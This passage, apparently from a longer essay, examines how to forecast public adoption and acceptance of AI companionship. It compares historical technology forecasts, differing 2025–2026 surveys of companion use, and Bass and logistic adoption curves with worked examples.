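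In 1969, Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, published a special issue of its magazine called *The Picture of the Future*. In it, executive vice president Julius Molnar predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century. He expected it to replace many shopping and business trips, and so reduce the need for dense cities. He also said it was hard to predict how people would respond to something new.

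The evidence for demand was thin. Bell Labs had placed 41 sets in the offices of one company, Westinghouse, and described the users' acceptance as enthusiastic. But those users could call one another on equipment their employer had installed for a trial, so their enthusiasm did not establish that they would have paid for it or wanted it at home.

Company officials also made numerical forecasts, but later accounts differ on the figures. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities for 1975, and the same million for 1980. Both versions were far too high. A year after the launch there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh, and Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* gives 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973 and nine in 1977.

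Picturephone ran over ordinary telephone wires, and *Anatomy of a failure*, by the former AT&T manager A. Michael Noll, calls the technology an impressive success and the service a market failure. Noll argued that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure, and that an ordinary call was enough for most people. NYU's *The PicturePhone* quotes his account of asking lecture audiences who would like to see the other person on a call, and then who would like to be seen. Some people raised their hands for the first question, but very few did for the second.

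Cost must have mattered more than Noll allows. According to Gizmodo, the service cost about $169 a month, or nearly $1,000 in 2013 dollars. It was also worth little until other people had it. Pittsburgh had 33 sets, so each owner could call 32 others in the city. But Noll's explanation for the company's persistence is convincing. He wrote that AT&T's own market research had found little interest, and that once senior managers commit to a product, such research gets distorted until only positive findings remain.

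Forecasters who expected video calling to stay unpopular were eventually wrong too. In 1992 Noll doubted that people had changed enough to want it, and Invention & Technology later argued that simulated eye contact could never come close enough to the real thing. They were right for years. Then video calling became a feature of computers and phones people already owned, and in 2020 the pandemic moved meetings and children's play dates onto it. In *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), the historian Andrew Meade McGee argues that people often adopt a technology suddenly when a crisis disrupts their habits. The sceptics had assumed that people's reluctance to be seen would not change, but it depended partly on price, equipment and what everyone else was doing.

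The vaguest forecast has held up best. In *The Picturephone System* (1971), a special issue of AT&T's technical journal, Jack Baird of Bell Labs wrote that it was reasonable to expect the service to become an accepted, normal way to communicate "eventually". A grader would mark this right if they took him to mean video calls in general, but wrong if they took him to mean AT&T's product. Because he gave no date, the forecast could never have been marked permanently wrong.

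### The mobile phone forecast nobody can pin down

The best-known underestimate is a forecast that the consultants McKinsey supposedly made for AT&T. *When Media Are New*, a history of communication technologies by John Carey and Martin Elton, describes a "reported" forecast from the 1980s that the total market for mobile phones would be 900,000 subscribers by 2000. AT&T left the business partly because of this forecast and returned about a decade later by buying a mobile company at a total cost of $16 billion.

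Other accounts give different details. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* says McKinsey announced in 1981 that the United States would have fewer than a million users in 2001, when it had about 130 million. *Research Demands on Demand Research* (2014) says the forecast was for 900,000 phones in use worldwide in 2000, when there were almost a billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of well over a hundred or about a thousand, depending on which version is correct. None of these accounts reproduces the study, and we can't tell what area it covered, what prices it assumed or whether it gave a range, so it should not count as a scored forecast.

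Stories of this kind also spread because they are funny. *Research Demands on Demand Research* tells the McKinsey story just after quoting IBM chairman Thomas Watson as saying there was a world market for perhaps five computers. According to Caslon Analytics, IBM explains the quotation as a garbled version of a 1953 remark by Watson's son, who said the company had expected five orders for one machine from a sales trip and got 18. In that version, the forecast covered only that trip and was too low by a factor of less than four.

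*When Media Are New* says that most forecasts for new media have been too high, although the famous McKinsey forecast was too low. In 1998, for example, Wall Street analysts expected 30 million satellite telephone subscribers by 2006, but there were about half a million. Part of the reason is the forecasting methods, which Elton (1991) reviewed in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*. Projecting sales from the early growth of earlier successes assumes that the new product will also succeed, so the result is at best an upper limit. Expert panels avoid that assumption, but specialists in a technology often have an interest in its growth. Elton found no evidence that surveys of potential users' opinions predicted demand. Field trials were little better, since even the rare successful ones had not led to wide use.

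Suppose a new service has a one-in-four chance of attracting a million users and will otherwise attract almost none. A forecast of a million will be far too high three times out of four, and a forecast of the average, about 250,000, will be wrong every time. An honest forecast would give both outcomes and their probabilities, but a company that has already decided to launch wants a single number for its business plan.

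### Votes on same-sex marriage

A dated forecast of attitudes did better. In April 2009 the statistician Nate Silver published on his website, FiveThirtyEight, the year he expected voters in each American state to reject a ban on same-sex marriage. He had fitted a regression to earlier state votes using three variables: the year of the vote, the share of adults who called religion important in their daily lives, and the share who were white evangelicals. Support for bans was falling by slightly less than two percentage points a year. On that trend, Maine and some other states would already reject a ban in 2009, and Mississippi would be the last to do so, in 2024.

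That November, about 53 per cent of voters in Maine chose to repeal the state's new marriage law, contrary to what the model implied. In 2012, North Carolina approved a ban in May, and Maine, Maryland and Washington voted for same-sex marriage in November, all as the model implied. Minnesota rejected a ban that November, a year earlier than forecast. The model was therefore right about four of the six votes. A forecaster who predicted that voters would always oppose same-sex marriage, as they had in almost every earlier referendum, would have been right about two.

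Six votes, four of them on the same day, are too few to establish much skill. But the two misses were both close votes and fell in opposite directions, as we would expect from a roughly correct trend with some noise around it. Silver's method, a simple model fitted to past data, also resembles what worked in the pandemic tournaments. He had the advantage of a trend that had been running for years, and his model did not need to identify its causes.

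The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, so voters never tested most of his later dates. A prediction of when couples in Mississippi could marry, based on the model, would have been nine years too late, even if the model was right about how the state would have voted.

### Cases that cannot be scored

In August 1978, weeks after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Gallup found that about 60 per cent of Americans approved of the method. People often cite IVF as an unsettling technology that the public accepted faster than experts expected, but showing that experts were wrong requires a forecast that can be checked against the poll. Warnings of moral uproar can't be checked this way if they gave neither a share of the public nor a date, and a minority could have been in uproar while most people approved.

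David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), predicted that Massachusetts would become the first jurisdiction to legalise marriage with robots, around 2050, partly because it had led the way on same-sex marriage. He gave a place, a legal change and a rough date, but no probability, and he didn't say how late "around 2050" could be. No jurisdiction allows such marriages yet, but this doesn't refute his prediction, since he didn't expect any before the middle of the century.

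### Comparing the two records

Forecasts one year ahead allow the closest comparison. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts had less than half the error of predicting no change on at least four of the five AI tests. The social scientists' error was about 30 per cent below the average benchmark error in their better round and no lower in the other. Technical forecasting looks more skilful on these figures.

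Some of that advantage comes from the choice of benchmark. AI scores were rising quickly, so a benchmark that assumed no change was easy to beat, and one that assumed the trend would continue would have been harder. The social scientists faced a straight-line benchmark as well as two that assumed no trend. The comparison also favours the AI forecasts because it compares the median forecast of several hundred AI enthusiasts with the average accuracy of individual teams.

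A year is also too short to show skill at forecasting attitudes that change slowly. Suppose acceptance of AI partners rises by one percentage point a year. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a forecaster who knew the exact trend would score about the same after a year as one who predicted no change. After ten years, acceptance would have risen by ten points, enough to distinguish the two forecasters, but almost nobody has recorded and scored forecasts of attitudes over such a long period.

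The longer-range social forecasts that people remember are a poor sample. Picturephone is famous because it failed, while nobody retells an accurate sales forecast for an ordinary product. For technical forecasts, judges have graded every item on at least one list, the hundred from 1967 that Albright studied, but lifestyle was only one of many fields on that list that did worse than computing.

Picturephone offers a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because the same organisation made both kinds of forecast about the same product at the same time. Bell Labs correctly predicted that it could send moving pictures over the telephone network, but overestimated how many people would want them by a factor of hundreds or more. This is a single case, though, and people remember it because the demand forecast failed.

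After these corrections, the case for technical forecasting rests mainly on trends. AI test scores have recently followed steep, steady trends that forecasters could use, while most of the 12 social series had nothing comparable during the pandemic. Attitudes can also follow such trends, as the marriage votes did, and a simple model then seems to forecast better than assuming no change. Adoption of a new product looks harder to forecast than test scores or attitudes, because there is no trend to extend before launch and the forecaster must first judge whether the product will catch on.

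## Measuring where acceptance of AI companionship stands

A forecast usually starts from the current level of what it predicts. For AI companionship, recent surveys put that level anywhere between 4 and 33 per cent, and nearly all of them measure use rather than approval. The starting figure can affect the forecast more than any assumption about growth. A forecaster who expects companionship use in the United States to double in five years will predict 8, 32 or 54 per cent, depending on which of three American surveys she starts from. For a fifth of adults to use AI this way by 2031, use would have to grow fivefold from the lowest figure, but the highest figure is already above a fifth.

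### Four surveys of use

The middle American figure comes from a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll asked adults how often they used AI for each of eight purposes, and companionship was the least common (AP-NORC, *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*, 2025). The lowest figure is from *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. The highest is from the Elon University survey that Rainie directed. The British figure, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, comes from people questioned before a trial in which they talked to an AI system.

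| Survey | People | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2025 | 1,437 adults | Using AI for "companionship", on a scale from "almost constantly" to "never" | 16% ever, 6% daily |
| US, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Using chatbots "for companionship", yes or no | 4% |
| Same survey | Same adults | Using chatbots "for emotional support or advice", yes or no | 10% |
| US, May 2026 | 4,031 internet-using adults | Any of seven social or personal uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
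| UK, published 2025 | 2,028 adults | "Companionship, social interaction or emotional support" in the past year | 33%, with 4% daily |

### Why the figures differ

Most of the difference between 4 and 27 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. Two-thirds of Rainie's companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, which alone qualified them. The other qualifying uses were personal advice, discussing feelings, sharing experiences, company when lonely, roleplay and romantic chat. Multiplying the share of companion users who reported each use by 27 per cent gives the share of all internet-using adults, which we can compare with the nearest item in Pew's survey.

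| Nearest matching uses | May 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 18% | 25% |
| Discussing feelings, or emotional support and advice | 9% | 10% |
| Company when lonely, or companionship | 5% | 4% |

The surveys almost agree on the two narrower uses. We can't calculate exactly what the 27 per cent would be without entertainment, because many people chose several uses. But the figure must be at least 10 per cent, because 38 per cent of the companion users had asked for personal advice.

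The gap between AP-NORC's 16 per cent and Pew's 4 per cent is harder to explain, because both used the word "companionship". It is too large to be sampling error. AP-NORC's margin is 3.6 points for a share near 50 per cent but only about 2.6 points for a share of 16 per cent, and Pew's is about 0.6 points for a share of 4 per cent. A real decline is also unlikely, because chatbots were spreading during the seven months between the surveys. Taken literally, the results imply that fewer people had ever used AI for companionship by February than had used it daily for that purpose the previous July.

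The most likely explanation is that Pew listed emotional support as a separate use and AP-NORC did not. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day could choose emotional support in Pew's survey, but the closest option in AP-NORC's was companionship. Depending on how many people chose both, between 10 and 14 per cent of adults in Pew's survey chose at least one of the two, which is close to AP-NORC's figure. A pollster could test this explanation by giving each list to a random half of the same sample.

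Pew also asked only the 49 per cent of adults who had just said they used chatbots. AP-NORC asked everyone about "artificial intelligence", so someone who chats to a smart speaker could count in its poll but never be asked Pew's question. The answer options also differed. AP-NORC offered five ways to say yes, down to "less often" than several times a week, and 7 of its 16 points came from that last option. A person who had tried a companion app once might choose "less often" in AP-NORC's poll but answer no when Pew asked whether they "ever use" chatbots for this.

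Careless answers probably inflated AP-NORC's figure of 16 per cent too. Between 2 and 5 per cent of respondents chose "almost constantly" for every use on its list, including shopping and creating images, and some of them can't have meant it. If 4 per cent of adults used AI for companionship and 5 per cent of the rest said by mistake that they did, the poll would report about 9 per cent (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05). It would report 16 per cent only if one non-user in eight answered wrongly, which seems too many, especially as AP-NORC had already removed 89 interviews for rushing, skipping questions or repeating one answer. The daily figure of 6 per cent is more vulnerable to careless answers, because a few mistakes make up a larger share of it.

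Rainie's survey gives the clearest evidence of how much wording matters, because its 1,000 companion users answered several versions of similar questions. Twenty per cent ticked loneliness in a list of uses, but 38 per cent agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI "just to feel less alone". When the alternatives were a tool and "mostly a tool", 17 per cent described AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante, but 31 per cent said yes when asked simply whether they considered it a friend. The paired questions don't mean quite the same thing, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. Still, changing the wording nearly doubled the result among the same people at the same time.

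The British question was broad in a different way, because "social interaction" could include any friendly chat, and asking about a full year counts people who tried it only once. The sample may matter too. It resembled the census population in age and similar traits, but its members had signed up for a study about talking to AI, so they may have been more interested in it than most people. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI. The British and AP-NORC figures for daily use are close, at 4 and 6 per cent, so the surveys differ mostly on occasional use.

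*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. The match with the British figure of 33 per cent is a coincidence, because Gallup surveyed only young people, who use AI companions more than older people do, and most of its respondents lived outside Britain.

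Even questions about ordinary chatbot use produce gaps of this size. In Pew's February survey, 24 per cent of adults used a chatbot at least daily. In March, polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that only 8 per cent used AI at least six days a week (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 per cent had used a language model in the past week, well above the 49 per cent who told Pew in February that they used chatbots at all. Few people have a reason to hide that they use a chatbot for email, so stigma need not be the cause of a several-fold spread between surveys, which is normal for a habit this new.

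### What people hide and what they call it

Embarrassment may still make every figure too low. If a share *t* of adults use AI for companionship and a share *r* of them admit it, a survey will find *t* × *r*. In Iris's town *r* is about 13 per cent, which is why the doorstep survey finds 4 per cent instead of 30. Pew's 4 per cent could be just as far below the true share, or it could be nearly right, and we can't determine which from the survey alone.

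Embarrassment does little to explain the gap between Pew and AP-NORC. Both collected most of their answers online, without an interviewer, and both used the same potentially embarrassing word. Among people who did not use chatbots, only 3 per cent told Pew Research Center that fear of being judged was a major reason for not using them, and another 11 per cent called it a minor one. That question covered chatbots in general, though, and people are presumably more reluctant to mention an AI girlfriend than an AI search. Rainie found that 39 per cent of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and some of them would probably not tell a pollster those things either.

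Under-reporting distorts forecasts more when its rate changes than when it stays constant. Suppose that 10 per cent of adults use AI for companionship throughout a five-year period, but the share of them who admit it rises from 40 to 80 per cent because the practice has become more respectable. Reported use doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, although actual use has not changed. A forecaster who fits a growth curve to those reports will mistake people's greater willingness to admit use for growth in use.

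People may also under-report companionship without meaning to. Researchers at Stanford University asked users of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, why they used it, and compared their answers with conversations that some of them donated. Few users named companionship as their purpose, but in most of the donated conversations they sought support. A user who opens the app for a fantasy adventure and ends up discussing her divorce could honestly give "entertainment" as her reason.

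This helps justify Rainie's broad definition, because if people file companionship under entertainment, a survey that excludes entertainment will miss them. But the definition also includes people who have only asked a chatbot for a limerick, and the 27 per cent figure doesn't separate the two groups. The Stanford result can't be used to correct for this, because it comes from Character.AI users. Only 3 per cent of American adults told Pew that they used Character.AI, and people who chose an app full of characters may talk to it differently from people who chose ChatGPT for work. The donors also decided what to share, and those with the most intimate conversations presumably had the strongest reason to keep them private, so the donated set probably understates how much support people seek.

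### Rising use and low approval

Surveys suggest that approval of AI does not track its use, so a forecaster can't infer one from the other. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. Yet only 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 per cent expected a negative one. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults both to use chatbots and to expect a negative effect.

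The rise in chatbot use is probably real, although Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. The older wording includes anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change should have lowered the 2026 figure. In 2024 Pew also counted people who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users without asking them, but few of them can have knowingly used one.

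Many people use AI even though they expect it to weaken relationships. In one survey, Rainie and Anderson found that 69 per cent of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people and 65 per cent had used a language model in the past week. Those shares add up to 134 per cent, so at least 34 per cent of adults were in both groups. Someone can use a chatbot because it is convenient or her employer expects it, and still wish that chatbots had never become common.

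Someone who expects AI to harm society, for example by taking jobs, could still have no objection to a lonely neighbour's chatbot. Pew asked about companionship more directly in June 2026, when it surveyed 3,488 adults about people who use chatbots for loneliness, depression or stress. More Americans thought chatbots hurt such people than thought they helped (Yam 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). This still doesn't measure acceptance as a forecaster needs to define it, because people regard many habits they consider unhealthy as permissible.

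Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 92 per cent said they were unlikely to consider AI "as a potential romantic partner" and 88 per cent of the sample chose "not likely at all". The question was about respondents' own love lives, so it does not measure how many people accept AI partners for others. Most supporters of same-sex marriage do not want to marry someone of their own sex, so a survey that asked only about respondents' own wishes would have missed nearly all of their support. Mathur and colleagues similarly found that people supported AI agents for others more than for themselves, though the agents in their study were not mainly romantic.

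The answers from the remaining 8 per cent also need careful interpretation. Only 1.6 per cent of the sample chose "somewhat likely", compared with 4.1 per cent for "likely" and 2.0 per cent for "very likely". When nearly everyone rejects an idea, we would expect most of the few who are open to it to be lukewarm. A few respondents may have been joking or careless, or the order of the labels may have confused them. The whole group is only about 77 people, so a couple of dozen bad answers would matter. Rainie's survey, which is only roughly comparable, found that about 2 per cent of internet-using adults had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, so stated openness was about three times reported practice.

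These surveys therefore provide several baselines for the use of AI companions but none for acceptance. They also don't measure whether people think others approve of AI companionship (the injunctive norm), which may determine whether users talk about it openly.

### Choosing a baseline

A forecaster should first write down what she wants to forecast, then find a survey question that measures it. If she means AI as company for lonely people, the American baseline for the first half of 2026 is about 4 or 5 per cent, which two surveys with different methods support. If she also means emotional support, a baseline between 10 and 16 per cent is reasonable. She should give a range because the choice of question adds more uncertainty than the published margins of error, which cover only random sampling error.

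She then needs to keep the question's wording, time period, answer options, the other items in the list and the rule for who receives it the same, because changing any of them could change the answer. If a pollster has to change the wording, they should give the old version to a random half of one sample and the new version to the other half for at least one round. The difference between the halves shows how much of any jump came from the new wording.

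Asking the same question repeatedly is more useful than asking a slightly better question once, because a poll that always records twice the true share will still give the correct growth rate. In the polling that Edelman describes, which repeated its question, near-daily AI use rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. That increase is far too large to ignore, whatever the right level was in either month. Baselines can also go out of date quickly, since a forecaster who used the March figure in September would have started from less than half the August figure.

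The AP-NORC question on AI companionship, which an expert panel has used as the baseline for a forecast, has only one published result. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults about AI in September 2026, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports results on the pace of development, regulation and the political parties, and gives no new figure for companionship. If a repeat poll were the same size as the 2025 one, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 3.7 points, so a rise from 16 to 19 per cent could easily be chance.

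Use, approval and perceived approval need separate questions. To measure use, a pollster could ask, "In the past month, have you talked to an AI system for company?" To measure approval, she could ask whether it is acceptable for another adult to have an AI friend and, separately, an AI romantic partner. To measure perceived approval, she could ask respondents to guess how many of every 100 adults in their area would call each acceptable. Asking all three in every round would show whether reported use and approval rose together. If they did, respondents might also have become more candid about their use.

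The last step is to check the answers against behaviour. Donated conversations can reveal support-seeking that users describe as something else, and a company's logs can show whether reported daily use is plausible, although neither covers people who use other products. Pollsters can also use a list experiment, in which half the sample sees four harmless activities and the other half sees the same four plus AI companionship. Respondents report only how many they have done, so nobody has to admit to any particular one, and the difference between the two averages estimates the hidden share. But if individual counts typically vary by about one activity, a sample of 2,000 gives a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a practice that may involve 5 per cent of adults. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 40,000 people.

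If the next AP-NORC poll will resolve the forecast, the forecaster should start from 16 per cent, even if she believes only 5 per cent of Americans really turn to AI for company.

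## Fitting an adoption curve

Forecasters usually project use from a baseline with an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly while few people have the product, faster as more people get it, and slowly again once most of those who might want it have it. Marketing researchers have fitted such curves to products as different as hybrid corn and the video recorder. The curves describe adoption and are no guide to acceptance. Their weakest part is the ceiling, the highest share of the population that the curve can reach.

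### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which began as a description of population growth. If *U* is the share of people who use a product, *m* the ceiling and *r* the growth rate, then

*dU*/*dt* = *rU*(1 − *U*/*m*)

While *U* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and use grows almost exponentially. Growth in percentage points is fastest at half the ceiling and stops at the ceiling. But if nobody uses the product, the equation gives no growth, so it can't explain where the first users come from.

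Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, filled this gap with a model that he tested on eleven products. In his model, people adopt either because of an outside influence such as advertising or because they imitate existing users. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far (*U* divided by *m*), then

*dF*/*dt* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The coefficient *p* measures outside influence and *q* measures imitation. The first bracket is the yearly adoption rate among people who have not yet adopted, and the second is their share of the population. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, with *q* as its growth rate.

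*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) reports the averages as *p* = 0.03 for outside influence and *q* = 0.38 for imitation. With these values, eventual adopters take up the product at a rate of 3 per cent a year at launch, all through outside influence. When a fifth of them have it, the rate for each remaining person is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.106. Since four-fifths remain, new adoptions run at about 8.5 per cent of all eventual adopters a year, more than 70 per cent of them through imitation.

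The flow of new adopters then reaches a peak and declines, although total use keeps rising. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the time of the peak as

*t*\* = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

With the average values, growth peaks at ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46 per cent of eventual adopters have the product. The formula doesn't contain *m*, so a forecaster can correctly predict when growth will peak without knowing how many people will eventually use the product.

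Real products often take longer. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, gives the time to peak sales as 16 years in developed countries. Part of the gap may come from the choice of launch date. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, report that sales of really new household durables take ten years on average to take off, and that Bass advised against using his model before adoption reached 1 to 3 per cent of its peak level. The model can't determine the correct launch date for AI companionship. The peak would fall in early 2029 if counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but earlier if counted from the first companion apps.

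### Why two surveys can't fix the ceiling

AP-NORC found that 6 per cent of American adults used AI for companionship every day in mid-2025. Suppose a repeat survey finds 10 per cent at the start of 2028, and a forecaster wants the figure for the start of 2041. She can fit a logistic curve by hand, because the ratio of users to potential users who have not started, *U*/(*m* − *U*), grows by the same factor every year.

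With a ceiling of 25 per cent, the ratio is 6/19 = 0.316 in mid-2025 and 10/15 = 0.667 at the start of 2028. It has grown 2.11-fold in two and a half years, so *r* = ln(2.11)/2.5 = 0.299. Thirteen years later, at the start of 2041, the ratio is 0.667 × e^(0.299 × 13), or about 32.5, and use is 25 × 32.5/33.5, or about 24 per cent. With a ceiling of 60 per cent, the two ratios are 6/54 = 0.111 and 10/50 = 0.2, so *r* = 0.235. By 2041 the ratio is about 4.25 and use is 60 × 4.25/5.25, or about 49 per cent.

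| Start of year | Daily use, 25% ceiling | Daily use, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2030 | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| 2032 | 17.2% | 20.3% |
| 2035 | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| 2041 | 24.3% | 48.6% |

Both curves fit the two surveys perfectly, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 10 per cent. A third survey in 2030 would do little to distinguish them, because the curves are less than one percentage point apart that year. A pollster would need about 25,000 respondents to reduce the margin of error to half that gap, even if the first two surveys were exact.

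The poll figures are not exact. If the true figures were 7 and 9 per cent, an error of one point in each poll, the curve with the 60 per cent ceiling would reach 27 per cent in 2041. If they were 5 and 11 per cent, it would reach 58 per cent. Errors of this size are within the margin for polls as large as AP-NORC's. With the 25 per cent ceiling, the same errors move the forecast only between 20 and 25 per cent, since use has little room left to grow. The low-ceiling forecast therefore looks more precise, but only because the ceiling the forecaster assumed largely determines the result.

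Forecasters have to set the ceiling using something other than the early data, usually a judgement about who could want the product. Albers recalls that the German operator T-Mobile once thought only business users needed mobile phones, because they were short of time and often travelled. Millions of teenagers, who had plenty of time, later bought them. Forecasters who assume that only lonely people will want AI companions could be making the same mistake, but those who assume that everybody will want one have no better evidence.

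### How accurate fitted curves have been

More data are only a limited help in fitting an adoption curve. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. Each 10 per cent rise in the observed number of adopters was associated with a rise of roughly 5 per cent in the estimated ceiling, a 10 per cent fall in *q* and a 15 per cent rise in *p*. The fitted ceiling was often close to the last observation, which implied that growth was nearly over.

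They then simulated data from a true Bass curve with random noise, so the model was correct by construction, but the estimates still drifted. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could put *m* and *p* 20 per cent too low and *q* 30 per cent too high. For a product with a true ceiling of 25 per cent and average values of *p* and *q*, biases of that size would lower the estimated ceiling to 20 per cent. They would move the estimated peak only from 6.2 years to 5.8, because the errors in *p* and *q* partly offset each other.

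A forecaster can't correct for this by raising her fitted ceiling by a quarter. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can also drift the other way, depending on whether the true curve is skewed towards early or late adopters, which she won't know until most people have adopted.

The pattern is easy to find in recent work. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fits the Bass model to home solar installations. The fitted *p* was indistinguishable from zero, so the logistic curve fit equally well, and the fitted ceiling was 118,600 installations when 112,086 already existed. The ceiling may be right, because the fitted curve had passed its fastest growth more than a year earlier, but a biased estimate would also be expected to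 fall this close to the existing total.

A temporary slump can produce the same mistake. In their review, Goodwin and colleagues describe products whose adoption dropped after rapid growth and recovered only after several years. The slump was sometimes due to a recession and sometimes due to buyers waiting for a better version. A forecaster who fitted a curve during the slump would probably conclude that adoption was nearing its ceiling.

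Choosing another formula doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) counted 29 models that researchers had recommended for this kind of work. Goodwin and colleagues found that many studies tested a new method against only a handful of later observations, and almost none gave a probability distribution for future adoption.

*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018), one of the fuller tests, compared four growth models on 25 series and found that the Bass and logistic models performed best. MacRae then gave 12 of the series to 250 British managers with forecasting experience. At the shortest horizon, the Bass model, the logistic model and the pooled forecasts of managers who saw the data in a table all had a little under half the error of predicting no change. Managers who saw a graph did much worse, with about three-quarters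 of the no-change error. A straight line through the last three observations did slightly better than any of these forecasts.

At the longest horizon, the error of the managers with tables was 30 per cent of the no-change forecast's error, compared with 34 per cent for the logistic model, 37 per cent for the Bass model and 39 per cent for the straight line. But measured as a percentage of the outcome, the managers' average error was 45 per cent and the logistic model's was 26 per cent, so the ranking depends on the measure. The test also favoured the curves, because MacRae had dropped the series that departed furthest from the usual S-shape, and because a declining technology has a known limit of zero, while the limit of a growing one is unknown. If a straight line is competitive even under those conditions, a forecaster looking two or three years ahead should have a good reason for choosing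 anything more complex.

### Borrowing a curve from another product

When a product has little history, forecasters often take *p* and *q* from an older product that seems similar. The best-known success is the forecast for DirecTV, an American satellite television service. *DIRECTV* (Bass, Gordon and colleagues, 2001) describes how the forecast, made in 1992, two years before launch, combined a survey of potential customers with "guessing by analogy". Managers chose cable television in the 1980s as the analogy over colour television in the 1960s. The forecast came close to actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. However, the evidence is five yearly figures for one product, and cable was an unusually close match because it sold much the same thing to much the same households.

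A broader test gave poorer results. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) forecast the sales of 21 electronic products launched in the United States after 1995, using parameters from 23 older products. They expressed each product's average forecast error as a percentage of its average annual sales.

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
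|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, picked with hindsight | 30.1% |
| All 23 older products, averaged | 53.3% |
| The five most similar products, averaged | 53.4% |
| The single most similar product | 64.9% |
| One older product picked at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, two sets | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on a random one, even though the researchers had compared the products on 13 characteristics, including price and portability. Averaging several analogies reduced the errors, but using more than five or six added little. A real forecast would probably have larger errors, because the researchers took each ceiling from the later sales they were trying to predict. Imitation also seemed to have become stronger since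 the older products came out, which nobody could have known in 1995.

Albers shows that averaging *p*, *q* and *m* separately across products can produce a curve unlike any of the originals, because each product's values are interdependent. He forecast sales of the video recorder from colour television, radio and the answering machine. Averaging the coefficients gave twice the true present value of sales up to the peak. When he instead averaged the timing and sharpness of the sales peaks and calculated *p* and *q* from those averages, the result was 9 per cent too low.

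The choice of analogy affects the forecast more than the arithmetic does. With the values Albers lists, colour television would reach 99 per cent of its ceiling after ten years, the answering machine 89 per cent, the mobile phone 35 per cent and the dishwasher 4 per cent. These are all successful products, because products that fail rarely leave enough data to fit a curve. A forecast based on such a list therefore has the flaw that Elton noted in projections from earlier successes.

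Someone forecasting AI companionship might borrow an adoption curve from social media, online dating or therapy. Like social media, an AI companion is cheap, always available and easy to use many times a day, but it doesn't become more useful as friends join. Online dating, like AI companionship, offered intimacy through a screen and embarrassed its early users. But satisfied users of an AI companion have a reason to stay, unlike people who have found a partner on a dating site. Therapy resembles the emotional support that many users seek, but it is expensive, and many people turn to it only when they are in distress.

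Most researchers advise borrowing only the speed of adoption and estimating the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of intentions. That is difficult here, because people are bad at predicting whether they will want something unfamiliar, and imitators won't know until they see others use it. In practice the analogy is likely to influence the ceiling as well. If a forecaster decides that daily companionship could reach 70 per cent of adults if it resembles social media, 30 per cent if it resembles dating and 15 per cent if it resembles therapy, the same two surveys give her these forecasts:

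| Analogy | Assumed ceiling | Daily use at the start of 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 70% | 54% |
| Online dating | 30% | 28% |
| Therapy | 15% | 15% |

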